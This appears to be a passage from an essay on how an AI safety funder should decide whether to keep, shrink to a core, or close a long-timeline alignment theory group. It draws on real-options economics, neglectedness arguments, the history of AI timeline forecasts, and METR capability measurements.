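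Chade and Schlee show that changing the units in which information is measured doesn't remove the result, as long as the first unit costs something. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, makes a more substantial change by letting the decision-maker pick the most useful study of any given informativeness. Information then never has increasing returns, and even a small amount always has some value. If she gets the least useful study instead, a small amount is almost always worthless. In the monitoring example, the flaw-finding test is a well-chosen small study and the 60% study is a badly chosen one.

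This makes the theorem a better argument against some small research groups than against others. Evaluators who know which decision a company is about to make can design a small study to inform it. It is harder to see how the theory group could do that, since no one yet knows which decisions its results would affect.

The theorem also applies to only one study at a time. A single study that is right 65% of the time would not change the company's choice of monitoring method. Two such studies, if independent, would raise its chance of choosing correctly from 70% to about 74%, because the staff would switch if both favored the second method. Information still has increasing returns here, but two small groups can supply it just as well as one large group.

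In some fields it is better to run many small studies than a few large ones. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, modeled a firm that tests new ideas on samples of its users and adopts the ones that seem to work. Small tests are nearly worthless if most of the benefit comes from ordinary improvements, so the firm should run a few big ones, as Radner and Stiglitz would predict. But if most of the benefit comes from rare, enormous successes, a small test is enough to spot them, and the firm should test as many ideas as it can. In about 1,500 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, they found that rare successes mattered so much that the average test, with around 20 million users, was unnecessarily large.

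If AI safety ideas are like Bing's, this is a good argument for trying many of them briefly, but a weaker one for founding many small organizations. Bing already had the engineers and the testing platform, and in the model the only resource a test uses is users. A safety lab could do something similar by giving each of its researchers a month to try unlikely ideas, without paying for another director.

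### Can a cause be too neglected?

Many philanthropists compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Against neglectedness* criticizes 80,000 Hours' version of this test, which defines tractability as the share of a problem solved by a given percentage increase in resources. Because an extra dollar is a larger percentage increase in a small field, small fields look better unless they are less tractable, and people often assume they aren't. The essay objects that this builds diminishing returns into the definition of solving a problem. If a field must cover a fixed cost of $2 million before it makes any progress, doubling its budget from $500,000 to $1 million solves nothing, however neglected the field is.

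In *A cause can be too neglected*, the Effective Altruism Forum user saulius (2020) came to this conclusion after looking at bait fish and rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody was working on either problem. This at first seemed an advantage, but it meant that anyone who started would have to build up knowledge from scratch, staff an organization entirely with beginners, and persuade people to care about something they had never heard of. A funder who wanted more suicide hotlines, by contrast, could pay existing organizations to expand. Saulius considers extreme neglect only a minor argument against starting new causes, and thinks that what people learn from trying one may outweigh it.

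Similarly, Oesterheld (2017) guesses in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that the first $10,000 in most causes goes to organizing, setting priorities and projects that later turn out to be poor choices. He adds that returns curves differ in scale as well as shape, so predicting what the next dollar will do requires knowing how much money a field needs as well as how much it already has.

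Feng expects the usual pattern of diminishing returns where the benefits come in separate pieces that add up, as with bed nets against malaria. Increasing returns are more likely where a standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it, where large investments must come first, or where people get better with practice. Feng's example is solar power, which attracted a large share of the record $386 billion that the world invested in renewable energy in the first half of 2025 but still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. That small share shows there is room to grow, but it doesn't show that the next dollar will do more than the last, and Feng doesn't claim that crowded fields are generally better. Among AI safety projects, a shared evaluation standard looks more like solar power, while grants to individual researchers for separate small projects look more like bed nets.

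The philosopher William MacAskill applied the idea to AI in an interview that appears in the comments on saulius's post. If people had only just noticed the risks of AI, he argued, they wouldn't know what to do, so early work would have increasing returns as they learned where they could contribute. He thought war between great powers might be just as important, but his community had already built the infrastructure to work on AI. He took that as a reason to continue with AI while a few people investigated what to focus on next.

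Another commenter suggested fixing the test by measuring neglectedness against the size of the grant a funder has in mind, not against one extra dollar. A funder who can spend $4 million on a new field should ask what $4 million would do there. A funder with only $500,000 may do better to choose a field that already has some organizations, even though more people work in it.

### When fixed costs matter less

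The F in the formula should include only what the funder would save by closing a program. If founding the program accounted for $1 million of its $2 million fixed cost, the funder should set F to $1 million when deciding whether to continue, which raises the threshold for closing it from 63% to 74%. If founding accounted for all of the fixed cost, there is no threshold, and the program can shrink smoothly, as in the case for gradual adjustment.

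The theory group's founding cost is already sunk, so the funder should keep the group as long as her probability of short timelines is below 74%. If the group didn't exist and she had to recover the $1 million founding cost within one year, she should start it only if that probability was below about 59%. If she could spread the cost over two years, the threshold would be 65%, almost exactly her present estimate. At that estimate she should clearly keep the group, but it is doubtful whether she should found it if it didn't already exist.

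Timing affects which costs a charity can still avoid. *returns functions and funding gaps*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the total a charity expects for the coming year from money that arrives unexpectedly during it. Unexpected money probably has diminishing returns, because the charity has already planned its year and paid for its staff and office. The expected total may have increasing returns, because the charity can plan around it. By the same logic, a small cut in the middle of the year may end only a group's least useful project, but a group that knows about a large cut in advance has to consider whether to keep its director and its lease.

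Fixed costs also matter less when the budget is large. With $100 million and the same two programs, each with fixed costs of $2 million, the funder should fund both until p reaches 87%. At that point the weaker program's budget drops from just under $4 million to zero. The people who work there still see their program close, but the cut is only 4% of the funder's spending. The drop can never exceed 2F, so its share of the budget shrinks as the budget grows.

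Programs that share facilities are cheaper to keep open together. If the two programs in the $10 million example used the same office and operations staff, opening the second might cost only $1 million more, and the funder should keep both up to 73%. If the second added no fixed cost, she would never have a reason to close it completely. How much programs can share depends on the work. When a reader suggested that people working on bait fish could borrow expertise from the rest of the animal welfare movement, saulius agreed that they could use its supporters and its experience with legislation, but not its corporate campaigns, because bait sellers have few customers who care about animal welfare. The evaluators and the theorists could likewise share an accountant more easily than a research director.

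Finally, the formula covers a single period, so it assumes the funder could reopen a program next year for the same F. If her estimate is 64%, closing the weaker program in the $10 million example is worth only about $100,000 a year to her. If her estimate then fell back to 60%, she would want the program again, and refounding it might cost many times that amount.

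## The case for keeping a small core in programs that lose priority

Restarting a closed research group is expensive. The funder would have to find another director, persuade researchers to leave other jobs, and wait while they learned to work together. A program can therefore be worth funding even when each year's work is worth less than it costs, because the money also buys the chance to expand cheaply if long timelines come back into favor. Economists call this chance a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today.

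### Why founding and closing have different thresholds

In 1989, the economist Avinash Dixit built the standard model of when a firm should start and stop production. The firm can make a product whose price rises and falls unpredictably. It must pay a set-up cost to begin production and running costs for as long as it operates. If it closes, it has to pay the set-up cost again to reopen. Dixit looked for two trigger prices, a high one at which the firm should open and a low one at which it should close.

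If prices never changed, the triggers for founding and closing a group would almost coincide. The theory group cost $1 million to found and costs $2.5 million a year to run. If the funder could earn 5% on her money elsewhere, founding such a group would make sense when its work was worth $2.55 million a year, enough to cover the running costs and $50,000 of interest on the founding cost. Closing it would make sense when its work was worth less than $2.5 million a year.

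Suppose the value of the work is uncertain and typically rises or falls by about 30% in a year. If a funder founds the group when that value is just above $2.55 million a year, it may be down to $2 million a year later, and she can't recover the $1 million she spent on founding. Waiting costs her very little, since the group would barely cover its costs. The same reasoning applies to closing a group. If the value falls to $2.4 million, closing saves her $100,000 a year, so she would need ten years of savings to pay for refounding the group once.

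With these numbers, Dixit's equations imply that she should found the group only if its work is worth at least about $3.5 million a year, and close it only if that value falls below about $1.9 million. Between those values, she should keep an existing group but not found a new one. This gap between the thresholds for starting and closing is called hysteresis.

The gap is wide because small losses are cheap to put up with. If the value is a distance h below the running costs, each year of waiting loses about h. A value with annual volatility σ takes something like (h/σ)² years to wander that far, so waiting to see whether it recovers costs roughly h³/σ². That is tiny when h is small, and h can grow quite large before it exceeds the cost of refounding. For modest founding costs, the exact solution is close to

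```
h ≈ (¾ · σ² · k)^(1/3)
```

Here k is the founding cost as a fraction of a year's running costs, and h is the fractional distance from break-even to either trigger. For the theory group, k is 0.4 and σ is 0.3, so the triggers lie roughly 30% above and below break-even.

The gap between the triggers scales with the cube root of the sunk cost, so a funder can't dismiss hysteresis just because her programs were cheap to start. If founding the group had cost only $125,000, an eighth as much, the triggers would still be about $2.9 million and $2.2 million, half as far apart as before.

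### From a price to a probability

For the funder, the probability-weighted value of the program plays the role of a price. Suppose a year of the theory group's work would be worth $5.5 million to her if she were sure timelines were long, and nothing if she were sure they were short. At even odds it is worth $2.75 million, slightly more than it costs. At a 65% chance of short timelines it is worth about $1.9 million, well below the running costs but just above the closing trigger.

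A funder who compared only this year's costs and benefits would close the group once her probability of short timelines passed 55%. With hysteresis, she should close it only above about 66% and found a new one only below about 37%. So her fifteen-point change of mind leaves her just inside the range where she should do nothing.

The comparison with a firm is loose in several ways. One is that alignment theory has no market price for a funder to look up, as the owner of a copper mine can look up the price of copper. The funder has to estimate its value, probably with help from a director whose job depends on the estimate.

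Dixit's price can rise without limit, but her probability of long timelines can't exceed 100%. If she reasons well, she also can't expect that probability to rise, since she would then have reason to raise it now. This limits how likely a reversal can be. If she gives long timelines a 20% chance today, there is at most a 40% chance that she will ever give them 50%, because otherwise the average of her possible future beliefs would be above 20%. If she gives them 5% today, the limit is 10%. The most an option on a program can be worth therefore falls as she becomes surer that the program has lost its purpose.

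A funder's beliefs can also jump, unlike the price in Dixit's model, which moves in small steps and so lets the firm act exactly at the trigger. A funder who followed the forecasters' revisions after METR's assessment of Anthropic might have passed the thresholds for shrinking a program and for closing it on the same day.

The deadline is the biggest difference between a theory group and Dixit's firm, which can reopen in any future year. A group that needs two years to rebuild is useless if transformative AI is eighteen months away. But an approaching deadline doesn't always favor closing. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, studied a firm whose cost of adding capacity rises every year, for example because competitors are buying up the best land. With a 5% interest rate, 40% volatility and a constant cost of expansion, the firm should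 wait until another unit of capacity is worth 3.3 times its cost. If the cost rises by 20% a year, it should wait only until the unit is worth 1.5 times its cost. If expansion will soon be impossible, it should invest as soon as the unit is worth more than it costs.

If AI companies are hiring the people who could restart a program, the funder therefore has less reason to close it and wait. But the model assumes that capacity has no running costs and keeps earning money after the chance to expand has gone, whereas a safety program has running costs every year and may lose its whole purpose at the deadline.

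She also learns by waiting. In her short scenario, transformative AI arrives within three years. If it hasn't arrived by then, she can rule that scenario out, and she will want the theory group back even if no researcher has published anything surprising.

### Suspending a program

So far we have assumed that the funder can only run the group or close it. In their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Robert Pindyck added mothballing, which means suspending an operation while paying a small amount to preserve it. For example, when shipping rates fall, the owner of an oil tanker can pay to lay it up, then pay for its upkeep until rates recover. Bringing it back costs less than building another. The owner now needs four trigger levels for shipping rates, at which to build, lay up, reactivate and scrap the ship. If upkeep or reactivation is too expensive, the owner should scrap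 the ship without ever laying it up.

Keeping a small core is the research equivalent of keeping idle ships, though researchers are more likely to leave. The theory group's core would cost $750,000 a year and produce about a sixteenth of the group's present output. At a 65% chance of short timelines, that output would be worth about $120,000 a year, leaving a net loss of $630,000, compared with $575,000 for the full group. Shrinking the group would therefore lose money even before any redundancy payments. At an 85% chance, the full group would lose about $1.7 million a year and the core about $700,000, so the core would be a much cheaper way to keep the option.

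In *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018) studied a firm that can mothball its operation or abandon it permanently. They found that mothballing is worthwhile only if the price is uncertain enough and its upward trend is strong enough. Without a good chance of recovery, the firm would be paying to preserve something it would probably never use.

Even when mothballing can be worthwhile, there is a range of prices just above the abandonment threshold in which the firm should keep producing at a loss. If the price falls further, it should exit. If the price rises far enough, it should stop producing and mothball, because the rise makes it more likely that the firm will want to produce again, and so more worthwhile to pay for upkeep. At the lower price, the firm could pay to mothball and then abandon the operation soon afterwards.

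A funder could face the same choice. She might keep a full team for a few months while she waits for an important forecast, then close it if the forecast makes long timelines look very unlikely, or shrink it to a core if the forecast makes them look somewhat more likely. The team's value may also trend upward, as mothballing requires. Each year without transformative AI is evidence for long timelines, so the value of a theory group will tend to rise in the worlds where she still needs one.

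### When research should stop early

Under some conditions, research should stop sooner than a simple comparison of costs and benefits suggests. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm whose research could produce a patentable discovery at any time. The patent's market value fluctuates, and the firm sells the patent at the current price when it makes the discovery. If the price is low then, the firm loses the chance to sell at a higher price later. It can keep that chance by stopping research while the price is low and resuming when the price recovers.

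Sunk costs still give the firm a reason to continue, but if they are small and discovery is likely to be quick, the firm should abandon the research while its expected profit is still positive. With no sunk costs, a 5% interest rate, 30% volatility and an expected wait of two years, Weeds's model implies that the firm should do research only while the patent is worth at least 1.9 times the expected cost of discovery. As the expected wait grows, the model approaches Dixit's.

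Most safety research produces results that the funder keeps when her priorities change. If the theory group proves an important result in a year when everyone expects short timelines, the result will still be available if timelines turn out to be long. The argument fits better where an opportunity can be used only once, such as a campaign that has one chance to get a legislature's attention. Even for ordinary research, though, Weeds is right about the role of sunk costs. If a project is quick and cheap to restart, the funder can stop it when she loses interest and doesn't need a core.

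### A rule for keeping or closing

For a program that she would otherwise close, the funder can compare the cost of a core with what it would save. Let u be the core's annual upkeep and λ the chance, in any year, that she will need the full program again. Without a core, she would then have to pay an extra restart cost R and wait D years longer, losing v for each year of delay. She should keep the core if

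```
u < λ · (R + D·v)
```

A small core is worth keeping if a year's upkeep costs less than the chance of needing the core that year multiplied by the sum of the restart cost it would save and the value that would otherwise be lost to delay.

The rule omits the discount rate and the chance that transformative AI arrives before the funder needs the core. If both are constant, they cancel out. If their sum is δ, the expected cost of upkeep, discounted to today, is u/(λ + δ), and the expected saving is λ(R + D·v)/(λ + δ). The denominators are the same, so δ doesn't affect which is larger. An early arrival would end the upkeep payments as well as the chance to use the core.

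Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that she will need the program again. If she does, having kept a core would save her $5 million in restart costs and two years of delay. Each year of delay would lose $3 million, because the theory group's work would be worth $5.5 million a year to a funder who was sure of long timelines, and the group costs $2.5 million a year to run. The total saving is $11 million, so she should pay up to $1.1 million a year for the core. This limit would stay the same if there were also a 20% chance each year that transformative AI arrived first. Her chance of ever using the core would be only one in three, but she would also expect to pay for it for about three years instead of ten.

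The table shows how the most she should pay each year depends on the assumptions.

| Annual chance of needing the program | $1 million restart cost, one year's delay | $1 million restart cost, two years' delay | $5 million restart cost, two years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200,000 | $350,000 | $550,000 |
| 10% | $400,000 | $700,000 | $1.1 million |
| 20% | $800,000 | $1.4 million | $2.2 million |

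At a 10% chance, the $750,000 core is a good buy if restarting costs $5 million, but slightly too expensive if restarting costs the $1 million she paid originally. The evidence on restart costs therefore matters a great deal. R should include only what the core saves, which is the cost of starting again with nobody minus the cost of recruiting people to expand the core to full size.

Delay matters at least as much as money. In the middle column, avoiding delay accounts for $6 million of the $7 million saving. A program that was expensive to set up might not need a core if it could restart within a month, but even a cheap program might need one if it would take years to rebuild.

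The cancellation fails when the chances change over time, as they do in the funder's own scenarios. Suppose she puts the chance of short timelines at 85%, and thinks that if they are short, AI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next three years. She will learn that timelines are long only if the three years pass without it. She can then expect to pay for the core for about 1.7 years, at a cost of $1.3 million, for a 15% chance of saving $11 million. That chance is worth $1.65 million, so she should keep the core. If the core saved only $7 million, the chance would be worth $1.05 million, and she should close it. She should keep the core if the chance of short timelines is below about 89% when it saves $11 million, or below about 81% when it saves $7 million.

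### How often forecasters change their minds

Applying the rule requires an estimate of how often a program that has lost priority regains it. Timeline forecasts are one source of evidence, and a few forecasters have left an unusually good record of theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their past median dates for AGI, defined here as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row adds the AI Futures Project's April 2026 revision, which moved both dates about a year and a half earlier.

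| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Over the whole period, both men's timelines shortened a lot. Kokotajlo had started even further out, at around 2070 in 2018. But during 2025 both pushed their forecasts later, Kokotajlo by nearly three years and Lifland by about four. Kokotajlo said he was mainly persuaded by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. Lifland changed his forecast partly because he and his colleagues had corrected errors in their model.

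Other forecasters made the same swing. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had been more conservative from the start, observed that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved toward its position in 2025, and that the first two moved back sharply in early 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated the current trend and put AI that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability about four years away. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revised its author's forecast toward faster progress and admitted a large error. He had expected AI to handle easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those it could handle on METR's tests, but the actual factor was about 20.

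The change in November 2026 went further. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that coding would not be fully automated until after October 2070. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. They now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work, not just coding, before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the author.

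Lifland had one spell of lengthening timelines in about five years of records, and Kokotajlo had one in about eight. Taken at face value, this puts λ somewhere between a 12% and a 20% chance a year. But the two work together and respond to the same evidence, so this is closer to one reversal than two, which is too little to give a funder a precise probability.

The 2025 reversal was also short. A funder who had closed her theory group in 2024 and began a two-year rebuild in February 2025, when Kokotajlo first moved his date back, would have finished in February 2027. By then he and his colleagues would have been expecting automated AI researchers within the year. She would have done better to ignore the swing. A core would have let her expand in time to use the extra staff for perhaps a year, which might not have justified the cost of hiring them. Brief swings like this are a better argument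 for hysteresis than for a core, because the case for a core depends on a reversal that lasts.

Recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd underestimated it too. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. If forecasters are still making this mistake, the next surprise is more likely to shorten timelines than to lengthen them, and the funder should use a lower λ. But they may have corrected it by now. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions were corrections that people should have made months earlier.

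Long-timeline work could also regain its value even if the forecasters are right, because these forecasts leave out a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause and governments to reach an international agreement. If that happened, a theory group might suddenly have ten years to work. A funder should add the chance of a slowdown to the chance that the technology disappoints.

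A funder's probability of short timelines could also change a great deal just because she came to trust one forecaster more than another. Kokotajlo and Lifland had access to the same evidence and the same model, yet their median forecasts were four years apart in January 2026. Ten percent a year seems a reasonable starting figure for a funder who thinks short timelines are likely but far from certain, though it would be much too high for one who is already 95% sure.

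### Stopping a core from becoming permanent

One objection is that nobody closes a core. Its annual cost is too small to attract attention, its staff believe in the work, and there is always some chance that long timelines will seem likely again. A funder who keeps a core in every program she once favored could end up spending much of her budget on programs kept in case they are needed later.

The rule makes this problem worse, because an unused core isn't proof of a mistake. If the chance of needing the core is 10% a year, there is a 59% chance that she won't need it in the first five years. But five idle years should change her estimate. Suppose she initially thought the annual chance was equally likely to be 20% or 2%. Her average estimate was 11%, which justified spending up to $1.2 million a year if the core would save $11 million when needed. After five years without a reversal, the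 2% figure looks much more likely, and her average drops to 6.8%. That justifies spending slightly less than the core's annual cost of $750,000, so she should now close it.

She is more likely to do so if she sets the conditions when she creates the core. She could give it a two-year grant that ends automatically unless she decides to renew it. Before each renewal, someone other than the core's director should reapply the rule with current figures for upkeep, restart cost and delay. She should also write down what would end the core early. She might close it if the people whose knowledge it was meant to preserve leave, since it would then save much less of the restart cost, or if a deadline is so close that the program couldn't expand and produce anything useful in time.

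Review dates also make a funder less likely to close the core in reaction to the news. If she would close it when she puts the chance of short timelines above 89%, she could wait until her estimate exceeds that level at two annual reviews in a row. The second year of upkeep costs at most $750,000, whereas closing the core by mistake could cost $11 million.

She shouldn't demand the same confirmation before expanding the program, because if timelines are long, each year of waiting loses $3 million. This means she will sometimes expand too soon. For example, a funder who followed Kokotajlo's median and held her review in January 2026 would have seen the median move from 2027 to December 2030 in a year and might have started hiring, but by April it was moving earlier again.

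## The case for closing deprioritized work and rebuilding it later

Instead of paying $750,000 a year for a core, the funder could close the theory group now and found a new one later if transformative AI turned out to be far away. People who favor this approach think she would then have enough time to rebuild, and some expect AI systems to do much of the rebuilding.

### Time to change course

Oscar Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that wrongly preparing for an early arrival of advanced AI is the easier mistake to correct, because it leaves years to make a new plan, while wrongly preparing for a late arrival leaves none. One commenter on the essay concluded that people should do short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if they get the chance, because waiting does little harm when timelines are long.

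Whether waiting really costs little depends on the program. Suppose AI arrives either at some random point in the next three years or in exactly ten years. The theory group's work is worth $5.5 million a year if it takes ten years, and nothing otherwise. If the funder keeps the group open and AI arrives early, she will have spent an average of $3.75 million on it for nothing. If she closes the group and AI doesn't arrive early, she will start rebuilding after three years, finish after five, and miss five years of work. Call the cost of that mistake L. She should close the group if

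```
p · $3.75 million > (1 − p) · L
```

where p is her probability of short timelines.

L is small if she can catch up later by founding two groups. Running two groups for the remaining five years would cost as much as running one for ten. If the two groups also achieved as much, closing would cost her only the money to found them. The table shows the probability of short timelines above which she should close the group, assuming that each dollar she frees does a dollar's worth of good elsewhere.

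| Missed work that a second group could make up | $1 million to found each group | $5 million to found each group |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 35% | 73% |
| 80% | 67% | 81% |
| None, so she founds only one | 81% | 84% |

At 65%, she should close the group if founding another costs $1 million and two groups could later make up more than about 82% of the missed work. If founding another costs $5 million, she should keep the group open even if two groups could later make up all the missed work.

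Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks people lose little if they prepare for short timelines and turn out to be wrong. Replying to Toby Ord's essay in favor of planning for a wide range of dates, he predicted that most short-timeline work would transfer fairly well to longer timelines, and that long-timeline work would transfer less well to shorter ones. Forethought similarly notes that short-timeline work builds a research community that could later take up other problems. If so, the funder could staff a new theory group partly from her evaluation team, and founding it would cost less. This is more plausible if the new program needs engineers than if it needs mathematicians. Another reader doubted that short-timeline work does so little harm if timelines are long, since AI companies justify racing by saying that powerful AI may be close.

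### Work that cannot wait

Delaney concedes that some long-timeline plans can't be rushed at the end. An international agreement may require many steps that have to happen in sequence. Movements and research fields compound, as today's members recruit and train the next ones. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many of AI safety's researchers and donors, at 10% to 25% a year. At 20%, a field that stopped growing for five years would stay about 60% smaller than if it had kept growing, unless it grew faster afterward.

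Other work depends on observations that researchers can make only once. A commenter on another essay about timelines gave the example of aging research, where much of the effort goes into following slow processes for years. A very capable AI could analyze the data quickly, but it couldn't go back in time to gather data that nobody had collected. A study of how government officials come to rely on AI advice would have the same problem.

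Theoretical research falls in between. Two groups can explore different approaches at once, but a proof that builds on another result has to wait for that result. ARC's fastest progress came about four years after its founding, and a second ARC founded at the same time might not have made that progress happen much sooner. The theory group therefore probably belongs below the top row of the table, though nobody has measured how far below.

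Greenblatt doesn't want to put off all work that takes a long time. In another comment, he calls efforts to build a community of people concerned with the long-term future "pretty underdone", and he thinks funders invest too little in retreats. He argues that these efforts produce flexible people who are trying hard to do the right thing. Such people could move to whatever work turned out to matter, which makes them a better investment than a team with one specialty when priorities are uncertain.

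### Does short-timeline work do more good?

The table treats a dollar's worth of good as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Greenblatt thinks short timelines offer more leverage, because fewer people are working on them now and it is easier to design a useful project for a world that closely resembles the present one. He also expects the risk to be greater if AI arrives soon, so most projects would have more risk to reduce, and he thinks people reason more practically about the near future. When he wrote the comment, he gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

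Delaney lists similar reasons to focus on early dates. If disaster is unlikely overall, much of the risk may come from AI arriving unusually early. He suggests that the typical disaster might happen around the 20th percentile of someone's timelines, the date by which they think AI has a 20% chance of arriving. But he also gives reasons to focus on later dates. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. Someone who considers disaster very likely may also think that most of the chances to avoid it lie in long timelines.

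Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on short timelines a bit stronger, and suggests aiming at the 30th percentile. That was about three years away on Greenblatt's numbers and roughly seven on Ord's. A theory group could do a lot in seven years, so a funder using Ord's numbers could accept Delaney's advice and still keep her theory group.

In Forethought's analysis, the value of work on AI takeover risk depends on how much it reduces the risk and how good the future would be without a takeover. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI fully automated AI research in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power. By that estimate, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

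The range comes from two people's rough estimates. The difference is 29% using Mia Taylor's numbers and 54% using William MacAskill's. They disagree much more about how likely a very good future is, so the agreement on the ratio shouldn't give a funder much confidence. Forethought also finds that the advantage of a later date doesn't last. It values the 2045 future no more highly than the 2027 one, largely because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence over it.

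Suppose the funder accepts the 30% to 50% estimate, and her long scenario means an arrival not long after 2035. With logarithmic returns and a 65% chance of short timelines, the theory group should get 41% to 45% of her budget, up from 35%. This modest increase would matter only if she were already close to a threshold.

Forethought gives researchers and funders different advice because they differ in what they can achieve by the end of 2027. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field can start reducing risk immediately, and Forethought thinks it plausible that the additional risk reduction they could achieve in the 2027 scenario would outweigh the better future in the 2035 scenario. It points donors toward 2035 because it doubts that the field could make good use of tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027.

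The plan to close the theory group assumes that the money will do more good on short-timeline work, but the evaluation team is already at its most efficient size. A second team that took a year to set up would have at most two years left in the three-year window. A funder with $5 million can find good uses for her money more easily than one with $5 billion, but she should still know what she would fund instead before she closes anything.

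A funder who focuses on 2035 doesn't have to fund a theory group now. She could close the group and invest the money until she knows more. Forethought thinks a slower transition would be more likely to give donors a long period in which they could hire AI researchers of about human ability. Once an AI can do a job, a donor can pay for many equally skilled copies without recruiting each one. A funder who expects this has less reason to keep people employed until their work is needed.

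### Unfinished research as instructions for AI

Even if AI takes over research, people will still have to tell it what to work on. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that unfinished theories would help them do so. They could ask an AI to extend particular ideas from a partly developed theory, instead of relying more on the AI's own judgment about which ideas to pursue. He therefore sees value in research that humans alone couldn't make practical for decades, especially agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. Work on controlling or understanding today's language models is more likely to have uses soon anyway.

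If Nesov is right, part of what a theory group knows can survive in its papers and notes, which a funder can store for almost nothing after closing the group. But Nesov wants people to make as much partial progress as possible before AI takes over the research, so his argument counts against closing. If the group's work could direct AIs doing research in 2028, it has some value even on short timelines, and the funder has been treating that value as zero.

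Charbel-Raphaël, one of Nesov's readers, thinks short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-term research by "probably a factor of 10". He agrees that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but says its writers could be working on policy or the safety of existing models instead. He also worries that giving AI a mistaken theory could entrench the mistake, and that theorists have an obvious motive for believing their work will still matter.

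If theory work kept even a tenth of its value under short timelines, the expected worth of a year's work would rise from about $1.9 million to $2.3 million, assuming a 65% chance of short timelines. The group costs $2.5 million, so it still wouldn't pay for itself this year. To break even, its work would have to keep about 16% of its value under short timelines, rather than 10%. Both figures are guesses, but $2.3 million is comfortably above the closing trigger of about $1.9 million in Dixit's model.

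### Who would run the agenda?

Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, argued that a written agenda is worthless if nobody tells an AI to pursue it. He expected the leaders of AI companies, or AI agents they trusted, to decide what a large AI workforce studied. If the leaders didn't respect a line of research, the agents probably wouldn't work on it. He therefore wanted people with long-term ideas to focus on earning credibility and agreeing how the research would reduce risk.

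He also foresaw a period when AI agents could carry out research well but couldn't manage it. AI companies would then be eager to hire human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and would be more likely to pick people with recognizable credentials or good relations with the companies. A funder who closed her theory group might lose both the people who could have supervised the work and those who could have persuaded a company to take up the group's agenda.

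The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. In his view, several companies were close to the frontier and none could keep a lead for long, so outside researchers would need only one of them to keep selling access to nearly the best models. They could then run their own agendas without anyone's approval. They would need to be good at directing AI researchers, and he thought they should start building those skills.

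Other readers doubted that access would stay open. Lucas Teixeira expected companies that had automated their research to keep most of their computing power for themselves, which would leave outsiders too far behind to matter. Wentworth replied that he doubted alignment research would need so much computing power. Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might withdraw their best models once they became very useful for cyberattacks, or sell them only to large customers that had passed identity checks. If progress accelerated, a company 90 days behind the leader might have a model that trailed the leader's by as much as GPT-2 trailed GPT-4.

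Both sides have some evidence so far. Publicly available models can now do substantial research tasks. But Anthropic also has models it hasn't released, and Lorica notes that METR didn't get unrestricted access to them even while assessing the company. A small theory group that had just reopened would be unlikely to get more access than METR did.

### What AI can already do for a research program

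The clearest evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updates METR's estimates of AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, is now up to 27 hours for public models, and doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would manage month-long tasks by about September 2027 and year-long tasks by late 2028. After two years of rebuilding a group in the ordinary way, the funder might be able to buy a year of skilled programming for the price of running a model.

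METR found that AI models did much worse on tasks where good work is harder to recognize. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding or mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, but a good choice of research direction is harder to reward because its value may not be clear for years.

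This should worry a funder who wants to replace theorists with AI. Current models may be able to prove a precisely stated conjecture, but a new theory group also has to decide which conjectures are worth proving. The first result raises a similar concern about replacing evaluators, because their job is to design good evaluations and AI doesn't yet do that well enough.

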